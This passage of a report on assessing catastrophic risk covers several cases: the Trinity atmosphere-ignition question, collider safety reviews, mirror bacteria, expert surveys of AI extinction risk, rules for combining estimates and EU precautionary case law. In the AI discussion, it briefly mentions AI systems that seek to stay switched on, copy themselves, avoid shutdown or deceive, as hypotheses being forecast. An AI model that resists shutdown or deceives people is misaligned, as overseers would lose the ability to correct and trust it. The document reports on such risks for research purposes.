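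The physicists Konopinski, Marvin and Teller argued against this fear in a 1946 report. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. Air is mostly nitrogen, whose nuclei release energy when they fuse. But hot air also loses energy as its electrons give off radiation, which escapes through the cooler air around it. They deliberately exaggerated the danger by assuming that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they touched, and that each reaction would release as much energy as seemed possible. Even under these assumptions, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin was narrow only at around 100 billion degrees, which they thought a bomb could hardly reach. Heating enough air would also take far larger bombs than anyone was then planning.

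The 1946 report "Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" mentioned a "distant probability" that a nuclear reaction might spread through the air in some more complicated way. It called further work highly desirable because its argument was complex and lacked good experimental data. The first nuclear explosion, the Trinity test, had already taken place on 16 July 1945. Members of the bomb project had done the calculations and judged them in secret.

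In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had been prepared to cancel the test if the chance of global catastrophe was above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, cannot see how anyone could have calculated such a figure, since the 1946 argument gives no probability. Hans Bethe, a leading physicist on the project, told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up and that it was far too high. If Compton did mean the three-in-a-million limit, he was willing to accept an expected loss of about 7,000 lives, given a world population of 2.3 billion.

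Countries have since exploded bombs more than 2,000 times as powerful as the Trinity device without igniting the air. But weapons physicists made a serious error in a related calculation. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) describes the American Castle Bravo test of 1954, whose designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

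### Strange matter and the Moon

In 1999 some people feared that the RHIC, a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, could destroy the Earth by smashing gold nuclei together. One fear was that it would produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance containing a type of quark that ordinary matter lacks. A small lump of it, called a strangelet, might absorb nearby nuclei and grow until it had converted the whole planet.

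Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, in *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, found that the collider could cause a disaster involving strange matter only if four conditions held. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make them, and the lumps would have to be negatively charged, since ordinary nuclei repel positive ones. The reviewers considered each condition unlikely and saw no reason to delay the experiment.

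They also used a natural experiment. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have caused about 10²⁸ collisions between iron nuclei on the Moon's surface without destroying it. The same argument is even stronger against the fear that a collision could make empty space collapse into a different state, because such a collapse would spread at the speed of light from wherever it began. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened in the part of the universe that could have affected us, against 2 × 10¹¹ planned at the RHIC.

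The Moon argument is weaker for strangelets, however. A cosmic ray hits the Moon at close to the speed of light, so any strangelet it makes will be moving fast and may break up before it stops. In a collider, two beams meet head-on and could leave a strangelet almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, calculated that, given this difference, the Moon's survival might only limit the risk over five years to about 1 in 1,000. They found a tighter limit by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in space. Some of the resulting strangelets would be slow enough to survive and end up in new stars, which would then explode. Astronomers see few exploding stars, so the risk over ten years could be at most 2 in 100 million. But Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that even this limit fails if strangelets decay before they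 reach a star yet last long enough to do damage on Earth, so their own assessment relied mainly on theory.

Kent mainly criticised people for treating these limits as reassuring without considering the size of the loss. With six billion people alive, a risk of 2 in 100 million means 120 expected deaths, and he doubted that any government would have approved the collider if it were certain to kill 120 people. Jaffe and colleagues' weakest limit, 1 in 100,000, allowed for 60,000 expected deaths. In the first version of their paper, they wrote that a limit ten times weaker than that left "a comfortable margin of error", a claim they withdrew after Kent objected. Dar and colleagues had written that the RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but a risk of 2 in 100 million per decade, repeated for that long, would give a 63 per cent chance of destroying the Earth.

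Kent also compared the limits with British rules on nuclear waste, which aim to keep the yearly risk of serious harm to a small group of people below 1 in a million. Applying the same standard to everyone on Earth would require a yearly risk far below 1 in 10¹⁵. He acknowledged that the limits were upper bounds, not estimates, and that the true risk is zero if present theory is right. His argument is therefore against using the limits alone to justify the experiment, not against the experiment itself. He wanted society to agree on an acceptable risk in advance and experts with no stake in an experiment to help judge it, but neither happened before the RHIC began running in 2000.

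### Black holes at CERN

The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European laboratory CERN near Geneva, raised a different fear. Its collisions might create microscopic black holes if space has extra dimensions. Physicists expect these to evaporate almost instantly by a process called Hawking radiation, but nobody had observed it. A black hole that failed to evaporate might sink into the Earth and slowly consume it.

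Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that cosmic rays had already carried out the equivalent of about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and a billion on the Sun. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray might move so fast that it would fly straight through the planet. The Earth would stop a black hole with an electric charge, so the planet's survival is good evidence against charged ones. Stable, neutral black holes are harder to rule out.

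In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano assumed for the sake of argument that such black holes exist. How fast one would grow depends on the distance below which extra dimensions make gravity stronger. If that distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would grow too slowly to harm the Earth before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed the very old white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can see, because these stars are dense enough to stop them. The two ranges overlap, so they rule out danger to the Earth at any distance.

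This argument is much better than the Moon argument because it still works if the theory of evaporation is wrong. CERN's handling of the question is easier to criticize. Its management commissioned the review, and four of the five reviewers worked there. Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, notes that one of the four, Mangano, had also co-written the paper the review relied on most. In 2010 another of the four, John Ellis, called such reviews a "foregone conclusion", but added that the public had a right to expect CERN to make the case.

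CERN's officials also avoided giving probabilities, since people could multiply any figure above zero by the world's population. Giddings and Mangano found "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The reviewers turned this into "no conceivable danger", and a CERN committee then called their report proof of safety. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), Johnson observes that the argument for safety had changed since CERN's previous review in 2003, because the case for relying on black hole evaporation had weakened. The change does not itself indicate danger, but CERN was equally confident before and after it, which suggests that its confidence did not depend much on the argument.

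Construction of the LHC continued during the reviews, and critics failed to persuade a US court to intervene. The collider has since run for years without harm, but this is weak evidence that the decision to proceed was sound, because an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of disaster would also almost always end safely. Physicists have at least begun assessing the risks of the next machine earlier. Sokolov and Pshirkov (2016), in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production*, examined a proposed collider about seven times as powerful and considered natural sources of black holes that previous studies had not.

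### The chance that the argument is wrong

Ord and colleagues argue that a safety report can only give the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. To get the full probability, they use the same formula as for Carter and Peterson's doubtful cancer estimate, written here as

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed),

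where the vertical bar means "given that". It matters most when the stated risk is tiny.

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion, but one in every thousand reports of similar quality contains a serious flaw. Suppose also that the chance of disaster is one in a thousand if the report's argument is flawed. The case where the argument is sound then adds about one in a billion to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed adds one in a million. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the stated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error, so a more precise version of the original calculation would barely change the total.

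The result depends heavily on the chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, as the following figures show for the same report.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is flawed | Overall chance of disaster | Expected deaths among 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | 8 |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | 16 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 8,000 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |

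There is some evidence about how often arguments are flawed. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if they all checked papers as closely as the leading ones do. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong. Dar and colleagues' argument about exploding stars had around 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent.

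The chance of disaster given a flaw is much harder to estimate. Ord and colleagues showed that if society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC and the chance of a flaw was 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought nobody had justified a figure that low. But nobody had justified a higher one either, and most mistakes in a safety argument do not make the experiment dangerous. In 2005, for example, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed that the RHIC safety case had a flaw. It relied on the Earth's survival, which is weaker evidence than it seems because nobody would be here if the planet had been destroyed. The error went unnoticed for five years while the collider was running. When they corrected it, the limit on the yearly risk fell from 2 in a billion to less than 1 in a trillion.

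One objection to Ord and colleagues' reasoning is that it would forbid everything, even dropping a pencil. They reply, using a version of Hansson's symmetry check, that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end the world. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that they are wrong and the stated risk of one in a billion is right, the overall risk in their example is still about one in 10 million.

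As a remedy, they recommend adding independent arguments. If two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and share no assumptions, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. Giddings and Mangano's paper takes a somewhat similar approach, since its evidence from stars matters only if black holes neither evaporate nor keep their charge. But Kent warns that theoretical arguments and astronomical limits often share assumptions, so multiplying the chances of error can make a case look stronger than it is.

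### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules can exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, and living things use almost entirely one form of each. A mirror bacterium would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems recognize microbes partly by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. Natural predators might be unable to digest it, and it could then spread through soil and water as well as through people, animals and plants. One obstacle to its spread is that most food in nature would have the wrong handedness for it, although some nutrients have no handedness.

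In December 2024, 38 scientists called in *Science* for a halt to work that could lead to mirror bacteria, and published a 299-page technical report. Some of them had been trying to create mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Curiosity and possible uses had drawn researchers to the field, but they changed their minds after months of discussion with specialists in other subjects. Slashdot's *Scientists Discuss Next Steps to Prevent Dangerous 'Mirror Life' Research* quotes their conclusion that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. That conclusion alone would meet only Betz's permissive test, but the warning also rests on a known feature of how immune systems work.

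Critics mostly object to the timing. The Congressional Research Service's *Mirror Life* reports that the technology is more than ten years away by some estimates, and that some researchers question raising alarms and calling for moratoriums before anyone has shown that it is feasible. Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026), in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, argue that waiting for proof would defeat the purpose, because containment might become impossible as soon as the first experiment succeeds. They want the United States to promise never to make mirror life, even if it suspects another country is trying, and to work with China on shared restraint.

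By late 2026 several institutions had acted:

- UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on making mirror cells, and the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy said they would not fund attempts to create mirror organisms, according to ECOticias.
- The US National Academies held a workshop on the science, the risks and benefits, and possible ways to govern the steps leading to mirror bacteria.
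- The US government announced a ban on federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes biological agents more harmful, on 28 July (NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) carries the statement). In ASPR's *Stopping High Risk Life Sciences Research Policy* (2026), a footnote adds the creation of mirror organisms to the prohibited work.

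CITI Program, a research-training organization, points out that the American policy does not ban privately funded work, which would take further legislation. There is also no agreement on how far restrictions should extend. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce and may make better medicines, but the methods for producing them could also help someone build a mirror cell. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) presents where to draw the line as the main difficulty. In November, *Scientists Fear 'Mirror Life' Could End Humanity* (Nield, 2026) reported that scientists may now be able to detect mirror life. Detection could help expose a secret project or an escape, but it would not stop bacteria already spreading.

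### Reviewers, natural experiments and the price of waiting

The people who judged the risks of the atomic bomb and the colliders mostly wanted the experiments to go ahead. Some of the biologists who warned about mirror bacteria were arguing against their own research, so their conclusion is harder to attribute to self-interest. But they are not neutral, since they now organize meetings through the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, which also asked the National Academies to hold the workshop.

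Neutral experts may be impossible to find in some fields. Johnson cites CERN's statement that half the world's particle physicists use the laboratory. Ord and colleagues recommend a more practical safeguard, in which one team assesses the risk, another tries to show that the danger is real, and each criticizes the other's work. Kent had made a similar proposal in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), because a one-in-a-million chance of error, which scientists would normally ignore, is "alarmingly high" when the planet is at stake.

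The bomb designers relied on calculation. Collider physicists could also draw on billions of years of natural collisions, and only had to show that these were similar enough to their own. Biologists know of no mirror bacteria in nature, but this offers little reassurance, because it could mean either that such bacteria cannot survive or that they never arose. Biologists also cannot safely test this in the laboratory, since even a small trial might cause the full catastrophe.

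Waiting would have been most dangerous in the case of the bomb, because the United States was at war. Compton had weighed the risk against a Nazi victory, but Germany surrendered two months before the Trinity test, so by then a delay no longer risked that outcome. Delaying the RHIC would have postponed discoveries and left an expensive machine idle. Kent thought that more theoretical work, perhaps combined with cautious early experiments, would almost certainly have tightened the limits on the risk considerably, so a delay would have produced useful information. Forgoing mirror bacteria sacrifices very little for now, since nobody can make them. The loss will grow if governments extend the restrictions to mirror molecules that could become medicines.

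## What expert disagreement shows and how to use it

Each small panel of physicists that reviewed the colliders agreed that they were safe. Researchers have asked thousands of people to estimate the risk from artificial intelligence, and the answers range from no risk to certain disaster. When informed people look at much the same evidence and their estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, some of them must be misjudging what it supports. But their disagreement does not show who is wrong, or that the truth lies in the middle.

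### What the surveys measured

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 89 experts on threats to humanity and 80 "superforecasters", people with exceptional records of predicting short-term events. The institute encouraged participants to give persuasive reasons as well as accurate forecasts. The organisers' *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The experts' figure for extinction caused by AI was about 3 per cent, roughly ten times the superforecasters'.

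Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion barely changed either side's views. This is odd in theory, because the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same beliefs, and who know each other's conclusions and rationality, cannot go on disagreeing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that real people rarely meet these conditions, especially the condition that they start from the same beliefs. Karger and colleagues suggest that disagreement also persists because people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong. The participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years.

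The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in spring 2023 with a smaller group. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts spent eight weeks reading, arguing and looking for questions whose answers would change their minds. At the start, the median sceptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10 per cent, and the median worried participant at 25 per cent. By the end the figures were 0.12 and 20 per cent, and many participants did not attribute the change to the arguments. People who join such collaborations on other subjects seem more flexible. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24 per cent reported no change, and most of the rest said it was complicated.

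The two sides agreed on more than these figures suggest. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform people in nearly all economically important fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would do humanity severe harm within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. They differed mainly about speed. The worried group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so the project is better evidence of how little argument changes people's minds than of how large the risk looks now.

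In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in one of the largest surveys of the field. They asked 1,321 of them how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no time limit. The median answer was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent. The result also depends heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5 per cent among the audience at a Harvard event on the subject, who were asked a similar question before anyone had spoken.

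The most detailed study is a Delphi survey, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then revise their answers. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) recruited 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 completed all three rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 kinds of risk, participants spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm. The top level was catastrophe, for example more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. With no new precautions, their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2030 was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. For AI systems with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, the average was 21.5 per cent, or 12 per cent if companies and governments took cost-effective precautions.

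These figures look far more alarming than the tournament's, but a loss of $100 billion is far less severe than extinction. The participants also rated only the risks they knew about, which may be the ones that worry them most. Even after three rounds, they disagreed most about how likely catastrophe was.

### Why the experts disagree

One explanation for the disagreement is that sceptics have not encountered the arguments. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI. Only 21 per cent had a good knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. Of those who knew about methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly,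 compared with 41 per cent of the others.

But unfamiliarity can explain only part of the disagreement. Knowing about instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with thinking that people overstate catastrophic risks, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in that answer. Some of this correlation may arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its safety. Giving participants a short text on the subject made no significant difference in Field's study, and the institute's sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on their project without changing their minds. Field's sample is also weak, since only about a tenth of the people he contacted replied and most of the safety researchers came from one fellowship.

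In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the root causes of disagreement about existential risk from AI. They used language models to break down what guests on the Lex Fridman Podcast had said about AI, then compared more than 9,000 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments. About 40 per cent of the root disagreements were about causes, 26 per cent about forecasts, 19 per cent about present facts and only 11 per cent about values. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

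Podcast guests are not a representative sample, but the institute's participants also disagreed mainly about how the world works. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. The worried group began by observing that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones, and they put more trust in theoretical arguments with many steps. Evidence could in principle settle such disagreements, though it may come slowly, whereas it would do little to settle a conflict of values. One of the best short-term questions the participants found was whether testers would see AI systems develop abilities such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. They expected the answer, due by 2030, to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two groups.

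The scientist Michael Nielsen thinks people also differ in how much evidence they need to be convinced and how far they trust simplified models. He compares AI with climate science in the early twentieth century, when Svante Arrhenius and Knut Ångström reached opposite conclusions about carbon dioxide because they relied on different simple models. Scientists only began to develop satisfactory models in the 1950s. A government that concluded from the early dispute that warming was unlikely would have been wrong, though Nielsen chose the example with hindsight.

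Pride may also contribute to the disagreement. In *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, Handfield, Garcia and colleagues (2025) model a discussion in which everyone benefits from reaching the truth but each person loses something by changing their mind. Each debater then has a reason to leave the rethinking to others.

### Making one estimate out of several

A decision-maker who wants a single probability has to choose how to combine the experts' estimates, and that choice can matter as much as the estimates. Suppose again that three experts put the risk of a catastrophe at 0.1, 2 and 8 per cent. The ordinary average is about 3.4 per cent. The other common method is to convert each probability to odds (8 per cent becomes 8 to 92, or about 0.087) and take the geometric average. Multiplying the three experts' odds and taking the cube root gives about 0.012, which is a probability of 1.2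 per cent.

| Estimates (per cent) | Average of probabilities | Geometric average of odds | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 2 and 8 | 3.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| 0.001, 2 and 8 | 3.3 | 0.26 | 2 |
| 0.1, 2 and 50 | 17.4 | 2.7 | 2 |

A project that would either gain 5 or lose 200 has a positive expected value when the risk of loss is below about 2.4 per cent. A decision-maker who averages the probabilities should therefore cancel it, while one who averages the odds should go ahead.

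The ordinary average suits someone who thinks that one of the experts is right but has no idea which. Its weakness is that a single alarming estimate can dominate it, and it barely changes if the sceptic says one in 100,000 instead of one in a thousand. The geometric average changes much more. It also gives the same answer whether new evidence is applied before or after averaging. If a test result is twice as likely when the danger is real, each expert should double their odds, and the combined odds then double too. With the ordinary average, averaging first and then updating gives 6.5 per cent, while updating first gives 6.3 per cent.

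However, a single answer of zero makes the geometric average zero, whatever the other experts answer. Some researchers in the 2023 survey answered zero, so anyone using this method on the survey would first have to change or discard those answers. One person can't easily shift the median, but it doesn't reflect how extreme the other estimates are.

All three methods can go wrong if the experts have different evidence. Suppose everyone starts from a risk of 1 per cent, and two experts each make a separate discovery that doubles the odds. Each will report about 2 per cent, and any average of their estimates will also be about 2 per cent, but the two discoveries together support nearly 4 per cent. If both experts had read the same study, 2 per cent would be right. A decision-maker can also use a rule that keeps the estimates separate, such as maxmin expected utility.

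### Track records, shared sources and interests

Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose outcomes were known by 2025. It seems sensible to give more weight to people who have been right before, but these results give little reason to favour either group. Both were too optimistic about green technology and underestimated progress in AI. In July 2025 AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which experts had given a probability of 8.6 per cent and superforecasters 2.3 per cent.

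These forecasts closed a month before the release of ChatGPT, and much of what the participants expected of AI is now out of date. Older forecasts are now mainly of historical interest. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported that the median expert gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance of arriving around 2040 to 2050.

The experts did better on all four of the AI questions the institute singled out. The same rapid progress in language models affected all four, so the results favour the experts by less than the ratio of about 65 to 1 that independent tests would give. Being right about the speed of progress also does not make someone right about whether it will end in disaster. Across the tournament, the institute found almost no correlation between people's short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk.

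Track records have a more serious weakness when the event has no precedent. A rule of always predicting no change did at least as well as the individual forecasters, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, but that rule would never predict a first catastrophe. Waiting will not do much to settle the disagreement either. If the catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to compare the forecasts. If it does not, and one expert had given it a 0.1 per cent chance and another 8 per cent, the outcome favours the sceptic by a ratio of only 0.999 to 0.92, or about 9 per cent.

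The institute did find that the median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's. Taking the median works best when people make different mistakes, and people who share sources tend to make the same ones. Kauk put the 2023 survey's question to 241 language models in November 2026. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent, a much narrower range than the researchers'. But the models' training data probably included published surveys, and they referred to experts, polls or forecasters in 18 per cent of their explanations. Their agreement therefore adds little to the evidence. Researchers who attended the same courses and read the same essays are less alike than the models, but it would still be a mistake, though a smaller one, to treat their forecasts as independent.

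Recruitment can have a similar effect. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the 2023 collaboration, and members of the effective altruism movement suggested the worried participants. Some of the Delphi experts put themselves forward. The figures depend partly on how participants were recruited, so they are not estimates of what experts in general believe.

Interests are harder to correct for. AI companies profit if people think the technology is safe, and safety organisations attract donations if people think it is dangerous. Nielsen finds this explanation of the disagreement too glib, because many worried researchers have given up fortunes they could have made at AI companies, and sceptics have a stronger interest in staying alive than in getting rich. That is a good reply to accusations of bad faith, but interests can also affect which jobs sincere people take and whose arguments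 they hear. A decision-maker can give extra weight to people who speak against their own interests, as some of the biologists who had hoped to create mirror life did.

### Three policies towards dissent

The simplest policy is to follow the majority. This stops a few eccentrics from dictating policy, but whoever writes the question can change the result. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of the 2,778 researchers, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. An official could therefore report either that most researchers see such a risk or that most do not. Whoever chooses the experts can also change the result by adding more from a field that favours their view. A majority may even agree that a risk is small when it is still too large to accept, as it would be if 90 per cent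 of engineers put the chance of a bridge collapsing tomorrow at 1 per cent.

A government could instead act whenever a credible minority gives a warning. *Big bang, low bar* defends such a policy, arguing that the bar for taking a warning seriously should be low when the possible harm is extreme. It criticises the journal *Nature* for dismissing concerns about AI as fearmongering when some of the field's leading scientists held them. The argument is persuasive as a case for investigating a warning, but less persuasive as a case for restricting an activity. If each of 100 honest experts has an independent 1 per cent chance of raising a false alarm, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one will. As with maxmin expected utility, opponents of a technology need only one such expert, and its supporters can respond by attacking that expert's credentials. A ban on superintelligence that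 lasts until scientists agree it is safe, as some campaigners demand, would give dissenters similar power.

Ignoring minority views is also dangerous when several developers can each go ahead alone, because the most optimistic one then decides for everyone. This problem is known as the unilateralist's curse. If five developers each have an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous project safe, the chance that at least one will start it is about 41 per cent.

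Jonathan Birch proposes a middle course in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), a book about beings that may be able to suffer. People who disagree can often agree that a rival's view is reasonable, because it has evidence behind it and nobody has refuted it. Birch calls the range of such views the zone of reasonable disagreement. If a view within the zone implies a realistic possibility of suffering, he thinks society has a duty to consider precautions, even if most experts reject that view. He wants panels of ordinary citizens to discuss which precautions would be proportionate, rather than leaving the choice to experts. A proportionate precaution is acceptable in principle, adequate to the risk, no more burdensome than necessary and consistent with how society treats similar cases.

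A government could treat AI risk in the same way. The institute's project had equal numbers of sceptics and worried participants, so there was no majority to follow. But each side could summarise the other's arguments well and had thought carefully about the evidence, which makes a good case for putting both views in the zone. Citizens would then have to decide which precautions make sense when the risk might be 0.12 per cent or 20 per cent.

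Birch's proposal is harder to manipulate than a head count, because adding supporters to a view does not make it more reasonable. It is most vulnerable when someone decides which views count as reasonable. A company could pay for studies that make a doubtful view look respectable, or persuade a committee to declare an inconvenient one unreasonable. Organisers can also influence the citizens on the panel by choosing the briefings and speakers. Publishing the reasons for including or excluding each view would make such tactics easier to notice. The zone of reasonable disagreement also does not determine how strong the precautions should be, so much of the original disagreement may return when the panel meets.

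### Whether the estimates are good enough to use

Some critics, including Narayanan and Kapoor, think policymakers should not use these probabilities, because they are not based on a record of similar events. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, makes a related argument that a single probability would hide how much is unknown. It recommends reporting two figures, called belief and plausibility. If a die has a star on one face, no star on two others, and three faces nobody has seen, the chance of rolling a star is at least 1 in 6 (the belief) and at most 4 in 6 (the plausibility).

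The Delphi study also shows how much estimates can depend on definitions. Saeri and colleagues think many risk-management frameworks would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable, but they warn that small changes to their definitions could move some risks above or below 10 per cent. After a pilot, they raised the financial threshold for a catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion of damage a year.

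The economist Ezra Karger, who helped to run the tournament, gives the main reply in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Politicians who hold hearings on AI already assume that the risk is large enough to matter, but they rarely state a figure. Asking for one does not improve their guesses, but it lets other people examine them. This is a good reply to those who would rely on unstated guesses, but a weaker one to CSET, which also wants explicit figures and would give a range.

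How precisely a decision-maker needs to know the risk depends on what the precaution costs. Suppose a measure would cut the risk of AI killing everyone by a hundredth of its current level. With eight billion people alive, it would save an expected 96,000 lives if the sceptics' estimate of 0.12 per cent is right, and 16 million if the worried group's 20 per cent is right. At $10 million a life, even the sceptics should pay up to $960 billion for it, so both groups should accept the measure if it costs $10 billion, but their estimates would lead them to disagree if it costs $10 trillion. In either case, someone would first have to show that the measure reduces the risk by that much, and Saeri and colleagues did not ask their experts which measures would work.

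## What precaution has cost and saved in regulation

Regulators have restricted products on disputed evidence for decades, so there is a record of what happened when they acted and when they did not. The European Union has relied on the precautionary principle in much of its law on food, chemicals and the environment. Its founding treaty requires precaution in environmental policy but does not define it, so officials and judges have had to work out its limits.

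### Limits in European law

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) set guidelines for using the principle. Officials must first identify a potential danger and obtain as complete a scientific evaluation as possible. If the risk is still too uncertain to determine, politicians decide how much of it society should accept. Any measure must be proportionate to the level of protection they choose, and consistent with measures in similar fields where the science is complete. Officials must also examine the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, although protecting health takes priority over economic considerations.

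Under the European Commission's approach, regulators must review a precautionary measure as evidence arrives, but can keep it for as long as the science is inconclusive and the risk seems too high. Companies must prove safety where the law already requires approval before sale. The Wingspread statement makes this a general rule, but the Commission refused to do so. The Commission also wanted to stop governments from using precaution as an excuse to keep out foreign goods.

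A court tested these ideas in 2002. Farmers had long added small doses of antibiotics to animal feed to speed growth, and many scientists feared that this would breed resistant bacteria that could infect people. In 1998 the EU banned four of these antibiotics. Pfizer, the only producer of the banned antibiotic virginiamycin, sued, arguing that the EU was chasing "zero risk". The EU's own scientific committee had found too little evidence to justify a ban.

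The court upheld the ban on antibiotic additives. According to its press release (*Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives*, Times Higher Education, 2002), officials can act before anyone has proved that a risk is real, but not on "mere conjecture". To protect health, they may reject their scientists' advice, but only if they have examined the evidence carefully and impartially, including the scientists' reasoning. The court also said that officials may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk", as quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, a review of its case law.

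This gives European law a plausibility threshold, but a vague one, because the court's requirement of "some probability" of harm could describe almost any danger. In practice the threshold depends more on procedure, because officials who have not done a proper risk assessment are likely to lose in court.

Judges have recently applied similar standards to a decision to allow a product. In 2021 the Commission renewed its approval of the insecticide cypermethrin, although the EU's food safety agency had found high risks to honeybees, aquatic life and insects outside the treated fields. The Commission relied on measures to reduce exposure, and a lower court accepted this in 2024. On 18 December 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union overturned that judgment and annulled the Commission's refusal to reconsider the approval. PAN Europe's *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide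 Regulation* (2026), a letter from the campaign group that brought the case, explains that the lower court had failed to check whether the protective measures were realistic and whether anyone had tested the long-term toxicity of the product as sold.

A month earlier, the lower court had ruled in another of the group's cases that the Commission must not keep extending old approvals automatically while safety reviews are unfinished. The Commission had extended approval of the fungicide dimoxystrobin seven times. The cypermethrin ruling did not itself take the insecticide off the market, and PAN Europe's *European Commission delays ban on cypermethrin despite EU Court judgement* accuses the Commission of stalling.

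### Sunstein's paralysis objection

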